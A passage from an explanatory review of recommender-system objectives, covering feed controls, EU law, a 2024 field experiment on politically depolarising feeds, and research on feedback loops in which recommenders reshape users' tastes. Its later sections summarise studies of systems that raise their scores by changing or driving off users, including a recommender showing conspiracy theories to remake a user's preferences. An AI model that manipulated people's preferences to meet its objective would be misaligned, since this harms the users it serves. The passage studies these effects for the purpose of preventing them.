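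Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because they had so few participants. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance. The amount of unwanted content people saw did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because both systems deleted it. The participants also came from a university population and used desktop computers, while most people watch short videos on phones.

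In a test on 408 preference-video pairs labelled by participants, ranking with only a preference's name and two example videos placed a relevant video above an irrelevant one 91 percent of the time. Expanding the name into a rubric lowered this to 88 percent. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because people can read and edit the rubric, a trade-off that any written control may face.

Participants mostly asked for topics, such as "Beatles History", and seldom mentioned pacing, variety or compulsive use. The questions appeared next to particular videos, so people tended to think about what was on the screen. Item-level surveys have the same limitation.

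### Why individual control may not be enough

Stray objected to relying on controls, saying that most people keep the defaults and that choices that suit each person can still be bad for a community. The low usage figures support the first point. The second would hold even if everybody used the controls, because a person's settings affect what they read but barely change what others have a reason to write.

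Suppose 3 percent of users remove all hostile posts from their feeds, and among everyone else a hostile post gets 10 percent more readers than a civil one. The hostile post's total audience is then 0.97 × 1.10 = 1.067 times the civil post's, so publishers still have an incentive to post hostile content. Changing the shared ranking formula would change that incentive for every publisher at once.

The autonomy argument for letting users steer their own feeds is that whoever chooses a shared objective may be wrong about what others value. *Teachable Agents for End User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that one-size-fits-all curation marginalises people who don't conform to a platform's norms. Following accounts gave people less control over their feeds as recommendations took over, and Mosseri thinks their unease comes partly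 from a sense that "the experience is happening to them rather than being shaped by them". He also says that giving people more control is good for Instagram's business.

The argument for user controls is strongest for matters of taste. Nobody is harmed if one person's feed is full of guitar lessons, and the platform could not learn from surveying other people that this person wants them. The argument is weaker for political hostility, where one reader's choice affects others. Mosseri worries that extreme personalisation could undermine shared experiences, although he considers the present tools "unambiguously good". Controls also depend on a good default ranking, because a user who changes one thing about their feed still relies on the default for everything else.

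### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a choice of feeds but doesn't prescribe what platforms' recommender systems should optimize. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and, where they offer several options, to let users switch easily at any time. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The act doesn't require that option to be the default.

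DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* says most large platforms have made these options hard to reach or "non-sticky", so that the choice doesn't last. It calls for the European Commission to enforce the rule and then give users a choice of recommenders run by other companies. According to Meta's *User Control*, Meta offers a chronological feed of followed accounts, but people have to switch to it.

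Australia has moved towards making chronological feeds the default, and Instagram has objected. Judging by the like-count figures, such a rule would probably affect many more people than a menu option, though a large share might switch back. It is unclear whether the new default would be better. The Twitter audit found less anger in chronological timelines. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave people chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. A default feed could keep the ordinary feeds' quality terms without profiling anyone, because those terms don't depend on the viewer.

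## A field experiment with feeds designed to reduce political hostility

People can report whether they enjoyed a feed, but they may not notice that it has made them think worse of their neighbours. Around the 2024 US election, researchers tested four feeds designed to make supporters of the two main parties less hostile to each other and a fifth designed to improve people's knowledge of the news. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostility fell slightly, but participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse. A platform that judged these feeds by users' experience alone might therefore have rejected a change that was good for the community.

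### How the experiment worked

Participants installed a Chrome browser extension on a desktop computer. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the text of the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so everyone had the same delay.

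Each participant kept their ordinary feed for at least two weeks. The new rankings started in September or October 2024, depending on the ranking and the platform, and ran until February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election, and shortly before the inauguration in January. The researchers analysed 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week, and compared changes in each group's answers with changes in the control group's.

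### How each ranking chose posts

The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and took three from a competition judged by academics.

"Uprank Bridging" reordered posts and comments by how constructive they were. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scored each item on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranking used the average. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for divisive persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and for toxicity, such as insults and threats:

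score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a moving personal story that also attacks immigrants scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a dry explanation of a new law scores 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first. Penalties for divisive persuasion and toxicity lower the story's score to 0.15, so the explanation ranks above it. The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but they dropped that classifier because it mostly detected long comments.

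"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed. A language model had flagged many of the new posts as ideologically surprising, such as a post by a liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. Others took a position the person didn't share but came from sources they tended to agree with, or the reverse.

"Add News" inserted posts from 95 news outlets across the political spectrum, all with high reliability ratings. The posts matched topics in the person's recent feed and made up at most 15 percent of the feed.

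"Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that supporters of both parties were expected to like. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and the lower score determined its priority. Diverse Approval would therefore exclude a post that scored 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, even though its average of 3.5 would rank it above a post that scored 3 for both.

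This rule addresses a weakness of ranking by readers' stated preferences, which favoured the reader's own side in the Twitter audit. An insult to Republicans may please Democrats, but Republicans are unlikely to rate it a 3. X uses the same idea in Community Notes, the notes that users add to misleading posts, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

### What changed

The hostility index measured what political scientists call affective polarisation. It combined how much more warmly people felt towards their own party's voters than the other's with how much more comfortable they were having friends from their own party. The experience index covered four kinds of experience on each platform in the past two weeks: connecting meaningfully with others, learning something useful, encountering something that affected the person negatively, and encountering content they considered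 bad for the world.

The table shows changes relative to the control group, in standard deviations for the two indexes and in minutes a day for active use. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

| | Hostility | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
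| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All rankings combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

People rated their own party an average of about 40 degrees warmer than the other party on a 100-point scale, and the rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the researchers compare the effect to undoing two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

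Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, as in Facebook's test of its 2018 ranking. They also found none on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the combined changes in use, though tiny in minutes, amount to a fall of about 7 percent on Facebook, a rise of 11 percent on X and a fall of 11 percent on Reddit. X might therefore have had a commercial reason to adopt some of these rankings, while Facebook would have had a reason to refuse them. The researchers conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where it must lose business to benefit society.

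The combined figures for use may describe only the two Jigsaw-based rankings rather than all five. They are almost identical to the results the paper gives for those two alone, whereas the simple average of all five rows is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The combined survey results don't have this problem.

### Whether reported experience would have led a platform astray

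Add News is the clearest example of a conflict between the two goals of reducing hostility and maintaining users' experience, because it is the only ranking that significantly reduced hostility and worsened experience. A company that required new feeds to maintain users' experience would have rejected both Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Rejecting Challenging Stereotypes would have lost little, because it had no clear effect on hostility.

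Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced hostility almost as much as Add News, without a significant drop in reported experience. It would probably have passed a check on experience, but the company could not have used that check to choose it over Uprank Bridging or Diverse Approval, because all three had similar experience results. In this experiment, reported experience more often failed to distinguish feeds by their effect on hostility than pointed in the wrong direction. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the five feeds reliably, so this pattern could change in a larger study.

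The evidence that the rankings worsened experience is also stronger than the evidence that they reduced hostility. Judging by the reported standard errors, if the rankings had no effect, chance would produce a combined result at least this large about 2 percent of the time for hostility and 0.2 percent for experience. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for that would require a figure below 0.5 percent, which only the experience result would meet. The 1.5-degree change on the warmth scale, taken alone, isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

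It is also unclear what got worse. The paper's abstract refers to more negative experiences, but the index would also fall if people made fewer meaningful connections or learned less that was useful. One of the index's four questions, whether people saw content that was bad for the world, isn't about the user's own experience. Stray and colleagues don't report results for each question separately. If the decline came mainly from answers to the question about the world, users were complaining about harm to others, and the conflict between private experience and public benefit would look different.

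The new feeds were also first attempts, and Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account, suggests that users' experience may have suffered because the rankings never went through a cycle of user testing. It also suggests that more news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed some posts they might have valued. A platform could try to fix these problems before deciding it had to choose between reducing hostility and preserving users' experience.

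Drop-out makes the results less certain. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 55 percent kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Those who left during the first week can't have been reacting to the new rankings, which hadn't started. Later response rates were similar across the groups, but different kinds of people may have left each group. If those who most disliked the added news removed the extension, the survey would understate how much people disliked it. The remaining participants had also agreed to install software that recorded their feeds, for a promised $10.

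The extension changed only desktop feeds, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. If a typical participant did half their scrolling on a phone, and the effects grow in proportion to exposure, changing the phone feeds too would double both the effect on hostility and the decline in user experience.

Both results came from users' answers. Participants' answers about their feeds gave no sign that hostility had fallen, but researchers could see the drop when they compared the same people's answers about the other party with those of a control group. User feedback can therefore reveal some harms to a community if someone thinks to ask about them, though not harm to people who never answer, such as targets of abuse who have left the platform.

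A platform could ask such questions in its launch tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, it would need about 17,400 answers in each group, which is more than this experiment had.

### How the results compare with other experiments

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra flagged posts to the feeds of another.

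People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this 2.1, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which also shrinks when they cool towards their own. The effect on warmth towards the other party was therefore probably smaller in Stray and colleagues' longer experiment. This is to be expected, because Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the flagged posts by 91 percent and surveyed people the day after the experiment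 ended.

In the X experiment, users' feelings and their attitudes to opponents improved together. In short surveys in the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. A platform would therefore have had a reason to make this change only if it asked people how they felt while they were scrolling rather than a few days later.

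Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. However, people whose feeds showed fewer flagged posts liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group. The study was too small to rule out a relative fall of this size, 16 percent, which would matter to a company.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, also found little sign of a conflict between reducing hostility and giving users a good experience. Researchers built feeds for 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). Ranking posts by engagement increased moral outrage. A chronological feed, and one designed to vary how extreme the posts were, showed people less contentious material and still gave them a positive experience.

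Experiments that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had less encouraging results. Different groups of users got chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources, or feeds without political advertising. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 2020 experiments changed other aspects of the feed. A chronological feed removes engagement ranking but doesn't select against hostility, and it also drops the ranking terms that demote low-quality sources. Showing people fewer posts from their own side may make room for more from the other side, but those posts can be just as hostile. The 2024 rankings that clearly reduced hostility selected posts for their tone or the quality of their source.

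The conditions of the 2020 experiments may also have mattered. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the study of chronological feeds did not account for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its algorithm around the election. If the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual, the comparison would understate the effect of the ordinary ranking. Their criticism concerned exposure to misinformation, though, so it doesn't establish that the ordinary ranking increases polarisation. A later experiment on X compared algorithmic and chronological feeds and found shifts in some political opinions but, again, none in hostility between parties.

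### What experiments on individuals miss

Like Facebook's own experiments, all these studies are limited because they changed the ranking for some readers but not for the people who write posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that these people also learn from the ranking what will spread, which over time changes the posts available to everybody.

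A simple formula shows what the experiments leave out. Let d be 1 for a person whose feed has changed and 0 for anyone else, and let p be the share of all users whose feeds have changed. Suppose that

change in a person's hostility = a × d + b × p

Here a is the effect of reading a different selection of existing posts, and b is the effect of everyone else's feeds changing, including how authors respond. An experiment compares people with d = 1 and d = 0 at the same p, so b cancels out and the difference is a. If a platform changed every feed, the effect would be a + b.

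About 7,000 people received the new rankings in the 2024 experiment, too few for any politician or publisher to notice. If the rankings' direct effect on hostility is −0.027 and the added effect of politicians and publishers responding to them is −0.03, a full launch would reduce hostility about twice as much as the experiment did. If the added effect is +0.03, a full launch would slightly increase hostility.

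Stray and colleagues expect b to help. They cite evidence that less polarised people share less polarising material, and they think politicians and journalists would write more constructively if that earned them a larger audience. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, political parties said they had become more negative to suit it, which suggests that authors do respond to ranking. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) similarly argues that ordinary users learn from likes that attention-grabbing posts succeed even when they are inaccurate. In Ceylan and Wood's research, adding a reward for accuracy reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement.

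But writers can learn to satisfy a classifier without becoming more constructive. A campaign could add a personal story and a few respectful phrases to an attack. If the researchers had kept their faulty nuance classifier and a platform had adopted it, people would have had a reason to write longer comments. Six months of testing on readers can't reveal this kind of failure, because nobody was writing for the new rankings.

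A platform could measure some of these effects by changing the ranking for entire countries or self-contained communities, so that authors there faced the new incentives. Countries are few and differ in many ways, so the estimates would be imprecise. A harmful ranking would also affect far more people than in an ordinary test.

The results may apply less well to feeds that are mostly video, because the new rankings were based on text and did not move videos that had no captions. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites a Meta court filing showing that people spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing posts from friends or accounts they follow. They spend most of the rest watching recommended videos.

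### Who should choose the outcomes

The case for including wider outcomes in a platform's objective resembles the case for regulating pollution. A reader who enjoys an insulting post benefits from it, but the post harms the people it insults and everyone who lives with the resulting hostility. Readers may also not notice a change in themselves. In the X experiment, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, even though their feelings about the other party had shifted.

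The objection is that somebody has to decide which outcomes count. In the 2024 experiment, academics chose the outcomes and judged the competition, and Jigsaw helped fund the two rankings that used its classifiers. Many of their decisions involved political judgment. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, so a ranking that penalises it may also demote justified protest. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out posts that were strongly partisan or excessively pessimistic, although pessimism may be warranted.

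Even the main outcome is open to dispute. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between dislike of the other party and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour, and their experiment reduced that dislike without detectably changing that support. They say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but their index doesn't distinguish between becoming fairer to opponents and merely becoming less attached to one's own side. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, 2026), a lecture by one of the study's designers, discusses how hard it was to construct outcomes and how far the project relied on toxicity scores.

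The objection applies equally to existing feeds. Ranking by engagement also determines which voices get attention, and companies choose it without asking the public. The objection is a better reason to choose outcomes openly, with the people affected taking part, than to leave outcomes out of the ranking. The researchers did part of this by publishing the experiment's main outcomes in advance, but participants had no say in choosing them.

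Some members of the team have since tried letting users choose. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a Bluesky feed with more than 60,000 daily users. Its sliders let people set how much weight the feed gives to posts they are likely to engage with and to constructive posts. Its makers say that they haven't found the correct values for an algorithm and that no algorithm is free of values. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that constructive posts can include anger and strong disagreement if they help people relate across a difference. Giving users the choice avoids imposing one group's idea of a healthy debate on everyone but, as with other user controls, people who enjoy hostile posts can turn the constructive slider down.

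## Simulated recommenders whose users change in response

People who correct a feed with a slider or a survey answer judge it by their current tastes. If the feed has shaped those tastes, their feedback may only confirm what it was already doing.

Suppose a person's interest in cooking videos is 0.51 and their interest in travel videos is 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, the system shows the topic with the higher measured satisfaction, which here equals the person's current interest. Interest in a topic rises by 0.02 when the system shows it and falls by 0.02 when it doesn't.

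| | Interest in cooking | Interest in travel | Measured satisfaction | Satisfaction by original interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Measured satisfaction has risen by 0.20, but nothing has improved by the standard of the person's original interests. It was also nearly an accident that the system showed cooking. If it had mistakenly measured the interest in cooking as 0.48 in the first round, it would have shown travel, and the interest in travel would have ended at 0.69. Frequent checks protect the designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but they don't help here because the feed changes the interests used to judge it.

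### Three feedback loops

This example is a taste loop, in which exposure changes what people like. It is easy to confuse with two other loops that need different remedies.

In an exposure loop, users' tastes stay the same, but the system gets feedback only on what it shows. If it underrates someone's interest in jazz and shows comedy instead, it gets no new evidence about jazz, so the mistake persists. Showing a few jazz videos would correct the mistake.

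In a strategic loop, people change their behaviour to influence what they see later. Someone may click "like" on a mediocre jazz song to get more jazz. Their tastes haven't changed, but a like no longer means that they enjoyed the song.

A user's likes for jazz may rise because the system discovered a taste for it, created one, or gave the user a reason to signal one.

### When interests run to extremes

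Early work on the taste loop used mathematics and simulated users. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represented a person's interest in an item or category as a number with no upper or lower limit. They asked when repeated exposure would push this number arbitrarily far from its starting point.

In the simplest version of their model, each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

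next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k as the item keeps appearing. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, for example, it approaches 1. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an initial interest of 0.1 grows to 11.7 after 50 showings, while an initial interest of −0.1 falls to −11.7. Repeated showings therefore produce extremes only if each one reinforces the existing interest rather than gradually satisfying it.

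Jiang and colleagues then let chance affect each change. In their first theorem, they assume that interest always has a chance of rising when it is above some level and of falling when it is below that level. Under a mild continuity condition, if the system keeps showing an item forever, interest in it will eventually pass any given limit, though it may come back. In their second theorem, they also assume that no single change exceeds some maximum and that, far from the centre, interest moves further out on average. Interest then goes to one extreme and stays there.

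These theorems concern endless exposure and don't give a speed, so Jiang and colleagues measured the speed in simulations. A simulated user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in that item by up to 0.01, raising it for some items and lowering it for others. Ignoring the item moved interest the opposite way.

Interests changed fastest when the recommender knew which items had the largest effect on interest and chose those. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five highest was second fastest. Two standard methods that balance showing favourites against trying items of uncertain appeal were slower, and random choice was slowest. All except random choice soon narrowed to five items. More accurate knowledge of what users like, which platforms seek from survey models, can therefore speed up the feedback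 loop between recommendations and tastes.

Adding a little random exploration to the recommender with perfect knowledge made users' interests change faster, because it brought up items whose appeal grew quickly. Larger amounts slowed the change.

Continually adding new items worked better, provided the recommender tried them. If it shows each item only a limited number of times, interest in that item can't move very far. Under random choice and the more exploratory of the two standard methods, interests nearly stopped drifting even when the pool grew slowly. The other standard method needed faster growth, and under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, interests drifted at every growth rate tested. A real platform gains new videos constantly but new topics only rarely, so adding items may prevent an obsession with one video but not with a topic.

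*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues treated users and items as independent, even though many recommenders predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation. They also noted that a platform can't observe interests directly, so it would need a good proxy even to detect the drift.

### Raising a score by changing the users

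Average satisfaction can also rise because different people are answering. Suppose half of a platform's users have an average satisfaction of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, for an overall average of 0.6. If half of the less satisfied group leaves, the overall average rises to 0.67 even though no one has become more satisfied.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a machine learning system will improve its performance by changing its users. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by shifting its audience toward people who are easier to predict. If training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, the system normally has no way to learn that driving someone away will help it later. The paper calls such an incentive hidden and shows that changing the training method can reveal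 it.

One test was a game in which cooperating lowers a player's immediate reward by half a point but raises its reward in the next round by a full point. Always cooperating yields 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When populations were large and replacements frequent, learners often cooperated, even though their own training still counted only immediate rewards. The replacement step favoured learners that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

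A company does something similar when it tests several rankings and keeps the one with the best results. Even if each ranking model predicts only the next response, the company may select a ranking that changes its users. Meta's month-long tuning of Explore is a weaker form of selection because it adjusts a limited set of numbers rather than copying whole models.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

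The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so their finding is that selection accelerated it. This happened only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Among less accurate ones, selection was associated with less drift.

One remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it caused. In tests, it greatly reduced cooperation in the game but made no significant difference to the news recommender. Once the groups of readers had diverged, a recommender suited to one group no longer suited another.

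### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed predicting how a recommender would change users' tastes before launching it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The model estimates a person's current tastes and uses them to predict the next choice. To test a new recommender, a company lets it offer items to the model, adds the predicted choice to the person's history, re-estimates their tastes and repeats.

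The company also needs a baseline for acceptable change. The paper uses two. One is the person's initial tastes, which the researchers consider very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is the tastes the person would develop if a recommender chose items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. They gave all three evaluations equal weight in the objective:

score = engagement by current tastes + engagement by initial tastes + engagement by tastes under a random feed

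In the cooking and travel example, a random feed would show each topic half the time, so interests would stay at 0.51 and 0.49 on average. A feed of cooking videos is worth 0.51 in every round under either baseline. The gap between that and the measured 0.71 shows the change in taste.

The researchers tested the objective on simulated users. A short-term recommender optimised for only the next choice, while a long-term one used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over ten choices.

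| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the users' original selves would have got nothing from its choices. Adding the penalty meant they would have benefited, but it reduced the recommender's engagement by 30 percent.

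Those scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which a platform wouldn't know. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender on estimated tastes instead, the penalty still worked. But the unpenalised version's combined score was 7.17 based on the estimates, when its true score was 3.36. A company relying on the estimates would have seen that the penalised version was better, but would have badly underestimated the harm the unpenalised version did.

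The researchers also designed the simulation so that the recommender could do better by changing users' tastes, because users with certain tastes were more predictable. They point out that not every real setting has this property. The random baseline is also questionable, because it depends on what is in the catalogue. If a site is full of gambling videos, a random feed will show a lot of gambling, and any taste for it that users develop will count as natural.

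### What later studies have found

Some more recent simulations use language models instead of hand-written rules to play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users received only action and horror films, then rated 500 films chosen at random. They tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and very different genres lower. This fits the earlier models' assumption that exposure creates interest. However, a language model may have learned this pattern from human writing about taste, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in people. The paper also calls for validation on other data.

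*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user two profiles. One comes from a real person's history and serves as an anchor, and the other changes as the simulated user reflects on what it has seen. Jiang and colleagues' simulated users had no such anchor. How far tastes drift in a simulation therefore depends partly on how researchers build the users, and only evidence from real people can settle which design is realistic.

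The best field evidence concerns the exposure loop. In the experiment with celebrity bedtime reminders, Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for a boost in their feeds with 100,000 who were not. For about a week in 2022, the platform ranked the reminders higher between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped for each person once one appeared. The boost therefore replaced at most one video for someone who might receive 400 in a day. Yet eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eligible group than in the other group.

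Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had shown these people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest, and that their responses to the reminder revealed it. In support, they found that the feeds had shifted towards categories that people interested in celebrities already tended to see. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games rose by 3.9 percent and the share about books fell by 2.4 percent.

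This explanation fits the persistence of the effect, but celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 percent over those weeks. People who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, which would change their feeds even if the reminder had revealed nothing about their interest in celebrities. Since the experiment recorded behaviour rather than tastes, the reminders may have created some of the interest that the system appeared to detect.

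These results confirm that a small change in exposure can redirect a real recommender for weeks, but not that real users' tastes run to extremes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, none of the five redesigned feeds changed political hostility by as much as 0.05 standard deviations over several months. That is far from a runaway process, though attitudes to a political party may be harder to change than an interest in cooking videos.

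### People who behave with the algorithm in mind

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for the strategic loop by changing what people believed about an algorithm without changing what it played them. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were told neither.

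People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who believed that listening time mattered. The first group averaged about three more uses than the uninformed group, and the second about three fewer. The message about listening time hadn't mentioned likes, so the second group's lower use suggests that people normally press the buttons partly because they expect this to affect their recommendations.

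The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

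Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This is plausible for people who had just heard that likes mattered, but less so for the comparison based on promised recommendations, because each person saw only one description of the study and neither description said which actions counted. The experiment doesn't establish how often people adapt their behavior to the algorithm on real platforms, where they have to guess how it works.

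About 47 percent of participants described doing something similar elsewhere, according to ChatGPT's classification of their written answers. The figure is rough because the classification varied considerably over ten runs. One person clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their history.

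Such behaviour can make a feed better, much as an unofficial user control would, but it complicates any revision of the objective. If a company announces that likes will count for more, people may press the button more often without enjoying anything more. Cen and colleagues warn that a new ranking could even get more likes because it is worse, as dissatisfied users try to steer it toward other content. Survey answers might change in the same way if people believed that a low rating would remove a topic from their feed, though the experiment didn't test this.

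### Which preferences should count

Even a company that could measure tastes perfectly would have to decide which tastes to satisfy. The numbers in the example are the same whether a person who now loves cooking videos is glad to have discovered them or has lost an interest in travel that they would have wanted to keep.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He loses 100 points by his current values when he sees the first one, but it changes him so that he gains 100 points from each one after that. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero he gets if it shows him none.

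Using a person's initial preferences as the standard doesn't reliably solve this. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that optimizes for his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first asks for his preferences, it will keep him believing them, and asking again later may not help because he will repeat the same answer.

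The 2024 paper compares eight possible standards and finds a serious problem with each:

| Standard for judging the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Ignores what people objected to before they changed |
| Initial preferences | Can trap people, or make them unhappy for the sake of an old goal |
| Preferences people would have developed without the system | Prevents the system from helping people improve on that course |
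| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May permit almost nothing |
| Immediate preferences, with no planning ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| One set of preferences treated as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Approval by every self the person could become | May permit only inaction |

The last standard allows a system to influence someone only if all their possible selves would prefer the result to having no system. It protects Bob, but it could prohibit a recommender from introducing someone to opera if one of their possible selves would resent it.

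Carroll and colleagues note that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. A difficult course that a student hates at first and later values could have the same rewards as Bob's conversion. Telling the two apart therefore requires judging how the change happened and whether the person had a fair chance to refuse it. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without having settled this question.

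### Remedies and their costs

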